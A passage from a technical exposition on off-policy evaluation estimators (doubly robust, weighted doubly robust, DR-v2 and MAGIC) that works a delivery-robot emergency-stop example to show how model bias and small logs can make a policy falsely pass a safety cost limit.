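$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\rho\,\hat Q\mid s\big]>2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\rho\,\hat Q,\ \rho\,Q\mid s\big]$$

The correction raises the variance above that of importance sampling when the weighted predictions vary too much for how well they follow the weighted true costs. For a robot model that predicts the same stop rate at both speeds, this happens when the predicted rate is above 0.445. Predicting 0.5 raises the variance to 0.54, and predicting a stop at every crossing raises it to 1.48, three times the variance of importance sampling.

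Predicting the worst case adds noise to the final estimate without making it more cautious on average, because the correction removes the caution. A safety margin therefore belongs on the final estimate.

A model can also get the total cost right without reducing the variance of the doubly robust estimate. If the robot's model has the two speeds' costs swapped, predicting 0.02 for fast and 0.20 for slow, its model-based estimate for the target policy is still exactly right, at 0.11. But the variance of the doubly robust estimate is 0.495, slightly more than with no model.

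### Rare events and smooth costs

A perfect model removes so little of the variance in the robot example because a stop either happens or doesn't. If a stop has probability $p$, the squared weighted cost averages $\rho^2p$, and $\rho^2p(1-p)$ of that is noise that remains even when the evaluator knows $p$. Knowing $p$ therefore removes only a fraction $p$ of that average. If stops were ten times rarer at both speeds, a perfect model would remove less than 2% of the variance.

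When the cost is smooth, by contrast, a perfect model removes almost all of the variance. Suppose the cost is brake wear, which has the same averages of 0.20 for fast crossings and 0.02 for slow ones, but a standard deviation of only 0.01 around each. Importance sampling has a variance of 0.088, almost all of it from the choice of speed. A perfect model lowers this to 0.0003, a reduction of 99.7%. With 1,000 crossings, the standard error falls from 0.009 to 0.0005, which is easily small enough to distinguish a cost of 0.11 from a limit of 0.10.

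What counts as noise also depends on what the log records. Suppose someone steps into the road at 20% of crossings, and the robot then makes an emergency stop every time if it is going fast and 10% of the time if it is going slow. The overall stop rates are still 0.20 and 0.02. If the log records the person before the robot chooses its speed, a perfect model that uses this information lowers the variance to 0.053, a reduction of 89%. Most of the remaining variance is state spread, which the evaluator can reduce by averaging $\hat V$ over additional crossings for which only the starting state is known.

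Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, give an exact ceiling for a related problem. They estimate the probability $\theta$ of an outage by running an expensive simulator, and subtract a prediction based on cheap features such as temperature and forecast load. There is no change of policy and there are no importance weights. If $\eta(X)$ is the true probability of an outage given the features $X$, the largest share of the variance that any predictor can remove is

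$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\eta(X)]}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

In the simulated power grid, the correction could remove at most about 64% of the variance, and this limit stayed about the same as outages went from one day in a thousand to one in a million. Doubling the noise that the features did not capture lowered the limit to 38%. For a predictor with a yes-or-no output, the share of variance removed approaches recall (the share of outages it predicts) times precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) as outages become rarer. If a predictor catches half of the outages and half of its alarms are correct, the correction would therefore remove about a quarter of the variance.

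The training data mattered as much as the features. Boosted decision trees trained mostly on hot days with high forecasts removed at least 60% of the variance at every outage probability. The same method trained on ordinary days removed 34% when the probability was one in a thousand, 5% at one in ten thousand, and nothing at lower probabilities. A log from a cautious behaviour policy is likely to resemble the ordinary days, since it contains few examples of the conditions that lead to harm.

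### The lower bound when nothing is assumed

Jiang and Li also asked whether another estimator could remove the noise that remains even with a perfect model. They used the Cramér-Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for unbiased estimators. This minimum depends on what the evaluator already knows about the system.

They considered the hardest case, in which the evaluator does not assume the Markov property, the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. The state is then the entire history of observations and actions. To simplify the proof, they assumed discrete observations and actions, no discounting, and a single cost at the end of the episode, which an extra final observation determines. For one trajectory, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least

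$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_{1:t-1}^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t[V(s_t)]\right]$$

The squared weights come from errors in estimating the probabilities of the next observation after each history and action. The fewer times the behaviour policy produced that history and action, the larger the variance of these estimates. An error affects the estimated cost in proportion to how often the target policy would produce the same history and action. Squaring this effect and dividing by the behaviour policy's frequency gives the squared weight averaged over the log.

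A doubly robust estimator with a perfect model reaches this bound. Its model-error term is zero, and the final observation accounts for the cost noise, so working through the variance formula step by step gives the same sum.

*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* extends the bound to continuous states and actions and to costs at every step. It proves that an estimator with a learned model can reach the bound as the data grow. If the behaviour policy is known and the evaluator uses cross-fitting, the model only has to converge to the true cost-to-go at some rate, however slow. If the weights are estimated too, the product of the two estimation errors has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A misspecified model never converges to the true cost-to-go, so it generally leaves some variance above the bound.

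For 1,000 of the robot's crossings, the bound on the standard error is 0.020. The model-based estimate without speed has a standard error of 0.006, which is possible only because the model assumes that speed doesn't matter. When a model-based estimate is much more precise than a doubly robust one, an evaluator should ask which assumption provides the extra precision and whether it is true.

An assumption about how crossings are related can also be correct and very useful. If ten crossings form one trajectory and the evaluator assumes nothing about how they are related, the variance per trajectory is about 8,700 with importance sampling and 6,200 with a perfect model. For 100 trajectories, the standard errors are 9.3 and 7.9 stops, compared with a true cost of 1.1. The earlier model that included speed and treated the crossings as unrelated had a standard error of 0.2. Over long episodes,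 bounds that use the Markov property are also much lower than bounds that don't.

The standard error calculated from a log of 100 such trajectories would usually be far too small, because most of the variance comes from trajectories in which nearly all the crossings are fast. A log of that size would almost certainly contain none of these.

### Removing transition noise by trusting the model

The variant that Jiang and Li used on the donation data, which they call DR-v2, also removes noise from the random choice of the next state. The ordinary estimator subtracts $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$, the model's prediction before the next state is known. DR-v2 splits this prediction into the immediate cost and the cost-to-go, and subtracts the cost-to-go of the state that actually followed:

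$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(c_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat c(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1})\,\frac{\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\right)$$

If an unlucky transition leads to a dangerous state, $D_{t+1}$ and $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ both rise and largely cancel. The ratio of probabilities keeps the estimate unbiased, but it contains the unknown true transition probabilities. In practice DR-v2 replaces the ratio with 1, and the resulting bias is at most

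$$\epsilon\,V_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest total absolute error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value of $\hat V$. For the permanently faulty machine, the bound over 100 steps is $0.02\times63.4\times100\approx127$. That is more than the highest possible cost, so the bound would not help anyone decide whether the machine meets a limit.

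DR-v2 can also give different answers depending on how the log records the same event. If it records an emergency stop as an immediate cost, DR-v2 is the same as the ordinary estimator and averages 0.11 for the robot, even with the model that omits speed. If it instead records "stopped" as a state that the robot enters, with a cost of 1 at the next step, the chance of a stop becomes a transition probability, which DR-v2 doesn't correct. The estimate is then 0.038 for every crossing, with no variance in the correction. This is the same as the model-based estimate, so the policy falsely passes.

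### Fitting the model to reduce the variance

In *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) chose the model's parameters $\beta$ to minimise the doubly robust estimator's variance directly. Ordinary regression minimises prediction error, but in this estimator the model is used to reduce variance. Jiang and Li's variance formula contains the unknown $Q$, so Farajtabar and colleagues rewrote the variance in a form they could estimate from logged data.

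The objective is simplest for one-step problems in which the target policy always takes one action $\pi(s)$ in each state:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(s_i)\}\,\frac{1-\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)^2}\left(c_i-\hat Q_\beta(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

This is a weighted regression on the examples where the logged action matches the target policy's. An action that the behaviour policy took 10% of the time gets a weight of 90, compared with an ordinary importance weight of 10. One that it took 90% of the time gets 0.12, compared with 1.1. When there are several steps, the method replaces the immediate cost with the importance-weighted cost from that step onwards, and multiplies each step's contribution by the squared importance weight of the steps before it.

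Suppose the robot's model has to predict one rate for both speeds. Minimising prediction error gives a rate of 0.038, while minimising the variance gives 0.2225. The second rate is wrong for both speeds, but it lowers the variance to 0.405, the same as with a perfect model, because it makes the weighted errors at the two speeds equal. However, 0.2225 is twice the target policy's true cost, so a model fitted to minimise the variance should be used only with the correction.

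Farajtabar and colleagues tested the method on the nine classification datasets that Dudík and colleagues used. In the results for four of the datasets, with five behaviour policies each, the method had a smaller error than a standard doubly robust estimator in all 20 cases. On handwritten digits with a random behaviour policy, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.031 for the standard estimator. On five multi-step tasks with five data sizes each, it had the smaller error in 24 of 25 cases, though often by a small margin.

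One of those tasks also confirms that a correction can increase the error. In ModelWin, a small problem designed to suit models, the model alone had an error of 0.06. With 32 trajectories, the error was 0.78 for importance sampling, 1.55 for the standard doubly robust estimator and 1.47 for the new method.

Kallus and Uehara (2019) later got less favourable results when they tested the method on three classification datasets in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. The method did better than the ordinary doubly robust estimator when the behaviour policy was random, but worse on all three datasets when the behaviour policy was closest to the target policy. They attribute the worse results to fitting too many parameters with too little data.

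Their alternative fits the model in the usual way, then replaces its prediction with $\zeta_1+\zeta_2\hat Q$, choosing only $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ to minimise the variance. Setting both to zero gives importance sampling, and setting them to 0 and 1 gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator, so with enough data the method is at least as accurate as either, even if the model is wrong. In a grid task with the smallest of three data sizes, its error was 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary estimator and 0.28 for the 2018 method.

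Bibaut, Malenica and colleagues (2019), in *More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning*, developed another doubly robust estimator and report that it beat existing methods in several environments and at various levels of misspecification. For logs from several behaviour policies, *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) identifies which model errors add variance. With the paper's estimator, the errors add no variance if each action's error, multiplied by the target policy's probability of that action, equals a weighted sum of the behaviour policies' probabilities of that action, with the same weights for every action. The robot's constant of 0.2225 is an example with one behaviour policy, because its errors multiplied by the target probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 9, the same as the behaviour policy's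 fast and slow crossings.

Fitting anything to the variance is risky when the log contains few harmful events. Iyanda and Arief's method fits only one coefficient, but with about two observed outages it could still increase the variance, and its confidence intervals were too narrow. The intervals became reliable at about 20 outages. The average log of 1,000 robot crossings has 20 stops at fast speed, so it barely meets that standard.

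In *Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024) choose the data-collecting policy and the model together to minimize the variance. Their data-collecting policy takes an action more often when the target policy favours it and when its outcome is hard to predict. For the robot, this means going fast at 74% of crossings, which would lower the variance from 0.405 to 0.073 with a perfect model. But collecting the data this way would cause 0.15 stops per crossing, above the limit of 0.10.

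## Normalised weights: the weighted doubly robust estimator

An evaluator with a fixed log can still change how the importance weights enter the estimate. The weighted doubly robust estimator, which Thomas and Brunskill introduced in 2016, divides each weight by the sum of the weights at the same time step. This often lowers the variance substantially but makes the estimate biased. With little relevant data, the bias can pull the estimate towards the cost of the behaviour policy.

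### Weights that add up to one

The ordinary doubly robust estimator multiplies the residual at step $t$ of trajectory $i$ by $\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}/n$. The weighted version replaces $n$ with the sum of the weights:

$$w_t^{(i)}=\frac{\rho_{1:t}^{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_{1:t}^{(j)}},\qquad \hat J_{\text{WDR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V\!\left(s_1^{(i)}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^{(i)}\,\delta_t^{(i)}$$

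Each weight is 1 on average, so in a large log the sum of the weights is close to $n$ and the two estimators nearly agree. In a smaller log the sum can differ more from $n$ by chance, and dividing by the sum cancels part of the error.

Suppose a log of 1,000 robot crossings contains 120 fast ones instead of the expected 100, but the stop rate at each speed is exactly right. Importance sampling then gives 0.130, and the doubly robust estimator with the model that omits speed gives 0.126. The extra fast crossings also raise the sum of the weights to 1,089. Dividing by that sum instead of by 1,000 gives 0.119, which is closer to the true cost of 0.11.

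If the robot's model predicts the same stop rate $k$ at both speeds, $k$ drops out of the weighted estimator, because

$$k+\sum_i w^{(i)}\left(c_i-k\right)=\sum_i w^{(i)}c_i$$

The result is weighted importance sampling, whatever rate the model predicts. A model that predicts a stop at every crossing triples the variance of the ordinary doubly robust estimator but does not change the weighted estimate. In this example, a model can affect the estimate only through the difference it predicts between the two speeds.

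### Why extreme weights do less damage

At each time step, the normalised correction is a weighted average of the residuals, so it lies between the smallest and largest residuals. When ten robot crossings form one trajectory, an all-fast trajectory has a weight of nearly ten million. If a log of 100 trajectories contained one of these, the ordinary estimator would multiply its last residual by almost 100,000, while the weighted estimator would multiply it by at most 1.

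The estimate can still fall outside the possible range. For a single crossing, with costs and predictions between 0 and 1, it can be anywhere from −1 to 2. Kallus and Uehara therefore describe the weighted doubly robust estimator as bounded in a weaker sense than weighted importance sampling, which always stays within the possible range. The ordinary doubly robust estimator has no bound that holds for all weights.

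With the model that omits speed, normalising lowers the variance per crossing from 0.466 to about 0.428 in a large log. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) explain this improvement in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*. For one-step problems without a cost model, they prove that normalising is equivalent in large samples to subtracting a constant from every cost before weighting and adding it back afterwards. The constant is the target policy's true value, here 0.11, which is generally not the best choice. For the robot, the best constant is 0.2225, the same rate as in the earlier model fitted to minimise the variance. Jeunen and Gupta recommend estimating the best constant once a modest amount of data is available, but they consider normalising a convenient default for very small samples.

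Normalising helps much more when the weights are extreme. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) simulates a system that shows users ranked lists, and compares a doubly robust estimator with and without normalised weights. With 14 items per list and 8,000 records, normalising cut the variance from 128.1 to 5.6 and raised the squared bias from 0.25 to 1.02, so the mean squared error fell from 128.3 to 6.6. With 8 items per list and 32,000 records, the variance fell only from 0.109 to 0.100.

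*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) reports a similar test on synthetic data with 1,000 to 32,000 samples. It finds that both versions of its doubly robust estimator converge to the truth, but that the errors of the ordinary version vary much more, mainly because its estimated weights do not average exactly 1.

### Conditions for consistency

Thomas and Brunskill prove that the weighted estimator converges to the true value even if the model is wrong, provided the behaviour policy covers the target policy. If all the data come from one behaviour policy, the only other requirement is a finite horizon. If they come from several, the proof instead requires an upper limit on the weights, however large.

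The proof divides the numerator and denominator by $n$. The numerator then converges to the average residual under the target policy, and the denominator, which is now the average weight, converges to 1. Adding the average residual to the model's prediction gives the true cost, as in the ordinary estimator.

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. Ten robot crossings satisfy its conditions, although the trajectory with the largest weight occurs only once in ten billion. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024) addresses a harder case, where the target policy often visits states that are rare in the log. Its guarantees for a doubly robust estimator depend on normalising the weights.

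Normalising can also hide a lack of coverage. If the robot had always gone slow, every raw weight would be 0.5, and the evaluator could tell from an average so far from 1 that coverage was lacking. The normalised weights add up to 1 regardless. With the model that omits speed, the estimate would converge to 0.02, the behaviour policy's own cost. An evaluator should therefore check the raw weights before dividing by their sum.

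### Bias when few trajectories have weight

Thomas and Brunskill state that with a single trajectory the weighted estimator is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value. This is true without a model, but generally not with one. A single trajectory has a normalised weight of 1 at every step, so the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{WDR}}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}c_t+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\left(\hat V(s_t)-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

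The costs average $J(\pi_b)$. The second sum averages zero if the model predicts the same cost for every action, but usually not otherwise. In a one-step problem, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat J_{\text{WDR}}\right]=J(\pi_b)+\left(\hat J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-\hat J_{\text{model}}(\pi_b)\right)$$

where the model-based estimates are averages over all starting states. The estimator takes the behaviour policy's true cost and adds the difference that the model predicts between the two policies. For the robot, the model that omits speed predicts no difference, so the average is 0.038. A perfect model predicts a difference of 0.072, which gives the correct 0.11.

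With a perfect model, the weighted estimator has no bias in a log of any size. The residuals then average zero after every state and action, so they still average zero when multiplied by normalised weights. With the model that omits speed, the bias shrinks as the log grows:

| Crossings in the log | Average estimate, model without speed | Average estimate, perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.110 |
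| 5 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.110 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.106 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Iguchi and Kishimoto's results fit this pattern. When they kept the weights normalised but replaced the learned reward model with the simulator's true expected rewards, the squared bias for 14-item lists fell from 1.02 to 0.0006.

A standard approximation gives the size of the bias in larger logs. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, derives it for normalised weighted averages in general. Applied to one-step residuals $\delta$, whose average under the target policy is $\bar\delta$, it is

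$$\text{bias}\approx\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho^2\left(\bar\delta-\delta\right)\right]$$

For the robot with the model that omits speed, $\bar\delta$ is 0.072. The average residual is 0.162 at fast speed and −0.018 at slow speed, so

$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{0.1\times25\times(0.072-0.162)+0.9\times0.309\times(0.072+0.018)}{n}=-\frac{0.2}{n}$$

The bias is negative because fast crossings have both the larger weights and the larger residuals. A negative bias is likely whenever a cautious behaviour policy produced the data and the model underestimates the cost of the actions that policy avoided, because those actions are rare in the log and so have large weights. This bias makes a false pass more likely. A model that overestimates the cost of those actions would bias the estimate upwards instead.

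For single crossings, the bias quickly becomes unimportant. With 1,000 crossings it is −0.0002, about a hundredth of the standard error. Over long episodes it can remain large because few trajectories have any appreciable weight. Suppose 100 trajectories of ten crossings each are divided as follows, in proportions close to what the behaviour policy would produce:

| Fast crossings in the trajectory | Number of trajectories | Share of the total weight at the last step |
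|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 39 | 3% |
| 2 | 19 | 12% |
| 3 | 6 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 | 51% |

One trajectory has half the weight, and even that one went fast at only four of its ten crossings, while the target policy would average five. After weighting, the last crossing is fast about 33% of the time on average, instead of 50%. With the model that omits speed, the estimated stop rate for that crossing averages 0.08, below the limit of 0.10. A hundred trajectories therefore leave about as much bias at the last step as five to ten single crossings would.

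### The 2016 experiments

Thomas and Brunskill compared the weighted estimator with ordinary doubly robust estimation, four kinds of importance sampling and the model-based estimate. They measured reward in three small simulated problems and repeated each test 128 times. They used tables of counts as models and assumed that an untried action ends the episode. For a constraint cost, that would be optimistic, because an episode adds no cost after it ends.

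**ModelFail** has two steps. One action leads to a state where the reward is 1 and the other to a state where it is −1, but both states look the same as the starting state in the log. The behaviour policy chooses the rewarding action 88% of the time and the target policy 12% of the time. Because the model has only one state, it cannot connect the reward to the earlier action. Thomas and Brunskill calculate that it predicts an expected reward of 0.38 for every policy, but the probabilities they state imply about −0.76 for the target policy.

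The model's error levelled off as the data grew, because the model converged to the wrong system. The weighted estimator's error kept falling, ending up orders of magnitude smaller than the model's and about ten times smaller than the ordinary doubly robust estimator's. The weighted estimator did about as well as weighted importance sampling without a model, because this model, like the robot's, predicts no difference between the actions and so drops out of the estimate.

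The result is reversed in **ModelWin**, where the model-based estimate had about a tenth of the mean squared error of every other method, including the weighted estimator. From the starting state, one action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6, and the other action swaps these probabilities. The system then returns to the start, so an episode of 20 steps contains ten such choices. The log records the true states, and the table of counts soon becomes accurate.

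Even a perfect model leaves residuals in this problem. After the first action it predicts an average reward of −0.2, so the residual is either 1.2 or −0.8. The behaviour policy takes this action 73% of the time and the target policy 27% of the time, and over ten choices the raw weights can reach about 22,000. Normalising limits their effect, but a few trajectories can still dominate the average. The model-based estimate uses neither residuals nor weights.

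The third problem was a 4-by-4 gridworld with episodes of up to 100 steps, in which every action has a predictable result. With the correct horizon, the model was very accurate. If the estimators used the same data to fit the model and to correct it, all the residuals were zero and both doubly robust estimates equalled the model's. When the researchers set the model's horizon to 101 steps, its predictions near the end of an episode were wrong. In one comparison of two nearly deterministic policies, the weighted estimator then had at most a tenth of the error of any other method. With a random behaviour policy, however, it did about as well as the ordinary doubly robust estimator and only slightly better than the model.

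These results led Thomas and Brunskill to develop a further estimator that blends the model with the weighted estimator.

### Upper bounds on cost from the bootstrap

A constraint check needs a margin for chance variation, and normalising makes that margin harder to calculate. Every trajectory's weight is divided by the same sum, so the trajectories' contributions to the estimate are no longer independent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives conditions for the usual confidence interval around an ordinary doubly robust estimate, and notes that the weighted version changes the quantity that interval applies to.

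Hanna and colleagues used the bootstrap instead, which estimates how much a result varies by recalculating it on random resamples of the log. They computed lower bounds on value. For a cost, the same procedure gives an upper bound:

1. Draw $n$ trajectories at random from the log, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the estimated cost on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times and sort the results.
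4. Use the 95th percentile as the upper bound.

The bound should be below the true cost in at most 5% of logs, but this rate is approximate. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe" because the bootstrap doesn't guarantee the rate for a finite log.

They compared the weighted doubly robust bootstrap with a model-based bootstrap, which fits a new model to each resample, and with several kinds of importance sampling. To save computation, the doubly robust version used one model fitted to the whole log, so its bounds did not include the variation from refitting the model.

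In Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, each step before the goal can be treated as a cost of 1. The behaviour policy chose actions at random, and the target policy needed about 35 steps to reach the goal. Over 400 trials at each log size, both new methods gave tighter bounds than importance sampling once there was enough data. Their error rates were well below 5%, although every method's error rate could exceed 5% when the log held only two trajectories.

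Hanna and colleagues used CliffWorld, a task of steering an object between cliffs, to test what happens when the model class is wrong. The cost depends on the distance from the goal and the size of the actions, with a large penalty for falling. They compared the misspecified polynomial models from the earlier example with linear regression, which matches the true motion, and ran 100 trials for each log size.

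The wrong model class left the model-based upper bound too high and also loosened the weighted doubly robust bound. Until the log became large, the latter was looser than the bound from weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. The weighted doubly robust estimator is consistent, so its error vanishes as the log grows, but a wrong model can still add enough noise to make the bound less useful. Hanna and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated cost-to-go may have increased the variance.

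They report that all the methods came close to the allowed 5% error rate in CliffWorld. With 100 trials, however, the estimate of a true 5% error rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could not reliably distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of, say, 8%.

The small-sample bias probably helped in both tasks. The random policy in Mountain Car was worse than the target policy, and the behaviour policy in CliffWorld was a noisier version of the target policy, so it was probably worse too. Bias towards the behaviour policy's cost would then raise the estimate and make the upper bound safer. Neither task paired a cautious behaviour policy with a more dangerous target policy.

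Hanna and colleagues warn that the bias is a problem for confidence bounds when the behaviour policy is better than the target policy. They consider it harmless for deciding whether the target policy improves on the behaviour policy, because a pull towards the behaviour policy's value should not make a worse policy look better than the behaviour policy. The bias can still matter when the target policy is compared with a fixed limit. The robot's behaviour policy has a constraint cost of 0.038 and its target policy has one of 0.11, so even a partial pull towards 0.038 can put the estimate below the limit of 0.10.

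Resampling also cannot produce events that are missing from the log. In the earlier log of 50 robot crossings, none of the five fast crossings ended in a stop, so no resample will contain a stop at fast speed. With the model that omits speed, the bootstrap's 95% upper bound is below 0.05, less than half the true cost, and the policy passes.

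## Blending model and weights: the MAGIC estimator

In Thomas and Brunskill's experiments, the weighted doubly robust estimator was more accurate than the model alone in ModelFail and less accurate in ModelWin. Outside an experiment, an evaluator rarely knows whether the model is accurate. Their third estimator, MAGIC (short for "model and guided importance sampling combining"), uses the logged data to set how much weight to give the model and how much to give the weighted doubly robust estimator. It aims to minimize mean squared error, and with little data it can put almost all the weight on the model.

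### Partial estimates

An evaluator does not have to correct every step of an episode. It is also possible to correct the first few steps with weighted residuals and trust the model for the rest. Thomas and Brunskill call the result an off-policy $j$-step return. They number the steps from 0, so the return uses weights up to and including step $j$. In the notation used so far, where steps start at 1, it is the weighted doubly robust formula with the sum stopped early:

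$$\hat J^{(j)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat V\!\left(s_1^{(i)}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{j+1}\gamma^{t-1}w_t^{(i)}\,\delta_t^{(i)}$$

With $j=-1$ the second sum is empty, which leaves the model-based estimate. With $j=\infty$ the sum covers the whole episode and gives the weighted doubly robust estimate.

The model's error at the uncorrected steps remains. In a large log, the remaining gap is the expected sum of the residuals at those steps:

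$$J(\pi)-\hat J^{(j)}\to\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=j+2}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t\right]$$

Suppose ten of the delivery robot's crossings form one trajectory, with a limit of 1.0 stops. The target policy's true cost is 1.1, and the model that omits speed predicts 0.38. Each corrected crossing adds 0.072 to the estimate, but the weights become more extreme:

| Crossings corrected | Estimate in a large log | Average squared weight at the last corrected crossing |
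|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | no weights |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 165 |
| 9 | 1.03 | 9,800 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 27,000 |

An evaluator has to correct at least nine of the ten crossings before the estimate exceeds the limit. Partial estimates work much better when the model's errors all come early in the episode, because a few moderate weights remove the whole bias. If the errors come late, only the noisiest estimates correct them.

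### The algorithm

MAGIC computes several partial estimates and takes a weighted average of them:

1. Choose a set of values for $j$ that includes $-1$ and $\infty$. In their experiments, which all had finite episodes, Thomas and Brunskill used every possible value.
2. Compute $\hat J^{(j)}$ for each value and collect the results in a vector $\mathbf g$.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix $\hat\Omega$ of these estimates. Each one is a sum of one term per trajectory, so the sample covariance of those terms, multiplied by $n$, serves as the estimate. This treats the terms as independent, although normalised weights share a denominator.
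4. Use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval $[l,u]$ around the weighted doubly robust estimate. If the original estimate lies outside, extend the interval to include it.
5. Estimate the bias of each partial estimate as its distance from the interval:

$$\hat b_j=\begin{cases}\hat J^{(j)}-u & \text{if }\hat J^{(j)}>u\\ \hat J^{(j)}-l & \text{if }\hat J^{(j)}<l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

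6. Find the blending weights $\mathbf x$, all non-negative and summing to 1, that minimise the estimated variance plus squared bias:

$$\min_{\mathbf x}\ \mathbf x^\top\left(\hat\Omega+\hat{\mathbf b}\hat{\mathbf b}^\top\right)\mathbf x$$

7. Return $\mathbf x^\top\mathbf g$.

Step 5 is delicate because the true bias depends on $J(\pi)$, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. Thomas and Brunskill decided against using the model's own estimate in place of $J(\pi)$, since that would assume the model has no bias. They also rejected the plain weighted doubly robust estimate, because its random error would then count as bias in the other estimates. The interval allows for that random error. They call this choice conservative, meaning that it underestimates bias when the log is small and becomes correct as the log grows. For a constraint check, however, underestimating the model's bias is less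 cautious than overestimating it.

MAGIC converges to the true cost if the set of partial estimates includes the weighted doubly robust one and that estimate meets its conditions for logs from several behaviour policies (coverage and an upper limit on the weights). As the log grows, the interval converges to the true cost, every variance shrinks to zero, and any estimate that stays biased loses its blending weight. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality to tighten the interval where possible, but this almost never changes the interval in practice.

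A fixed mixture of model and data would not converge in this way. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) points out that when a method fits a cost-to-go to a mixture of simulated and real transitions, any positive weight on the simulated ones biases the learning targets. Importance weights for the transitions could remove the bias in principle, but if the simulated and real transitions are deterministic and lead to different next states, the required ratio is zero or infinite.

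### Why a small log hides the model's bias

How much bias MAGIC fails to detect depends on the width of the confidence interval, which the paper describes inconsistently. The main text refers to a 10% interval, but the formula beside it specifies a 50% interval. The pseudocode in the appendix uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resampled estimates, which give a 90% interval, though the accompanying text again refers to 10%. The "10%" therefore probably means the share of estimates outside the interval. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) used a 50% interval when they reimplemented the bias estimate in *OPERA*, a later method for combining estimators.

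For single robot crossings there are only two estimates to blend. Suppose the weighted doubly robust estimate equals its large-log average of 0.11, with standard error $s$, and ignore the variance of the model's estimate of 0.038. The blending weight on the model is then

$$x=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\hat b^2}$$

With 1,000 crossings, $s$ is 0.021 and the 90% interval runs from 0.076 to 0.144. The model's estimate is 0.038 below the lower end, so MAGIC estimates the model's bias as 0.038, about half the true bias of 0.072. The model gets a weight of 0.23, and the blended estimate is 0.094. With 50 crossings, the interval runs from −0.042 to 0.262. The model's estimate lies inside this interval, so MAGIC estimates its bias as zero and gives the model all the weight.

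| Interval | 50 crossings | 1,000 crossings | 10,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 50% | 0.039 | 0.102 | 0.109 |
| 90%, as in the pseudocode | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.109 |

The limit is 0.10, so a log of 50 crossings gives a false pass with any of the three intervals. With the pseudocode's interval, a log of 1,000 crossings also gives a false pass, and the blend exceeds the limit only once the log has about 1,400 crossings. Including the model's variance and its covariance with the other estimate raises 0.094 only to 0.096.

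These figures use the average value of the weighted estimate, which varies in real logs. With 1,000 crossings, the weighted estimate alone falls below the limit about 31% of the time, and the blend does so more than half of the time.

MAGIC cannot detect the problem when the logs lack the actions that the evaluated policy would take. If the robot had always gone slow in the logs, both estimates would be near 0.02, and MAGIC would find no bias in either.

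### Where blending works

MAGIC is meant to minimise squared error, which treats underestimates and overestimates alike. By that standard, favouring the model in the smallest log is correct. With 50 crossings, the model's root mean squared error is 0.077, compared with about 0.09 for the weighted doubly robust estimate.

The Hybrid experiment is the best case for partial estimates. Thomas and Brunskill joined their two earlier problems, so each episode starts in ModelFail, where the log does not show the true state, and continues in ModelWin, where it does. They had in mind a robot that must first work out where it is, or a tutoring program that does not yet know what a student understands. The model is wrong about the first two steps and accurate about the other 20.

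Correcting only those two steps removes the bias. If the policies are the same as in the original problems, the raw weights cannot exceed about 55 after two steps, but they can exceed a million over a whole episode. MAGIC had a lower error than the model, the ordinary doubly robust estimator and the weighted one. It also had a lower error than a version of itself that could blend only the two extremes, $j=-1$ and $j=\infty$, so including the partial estimates improved accuracy.

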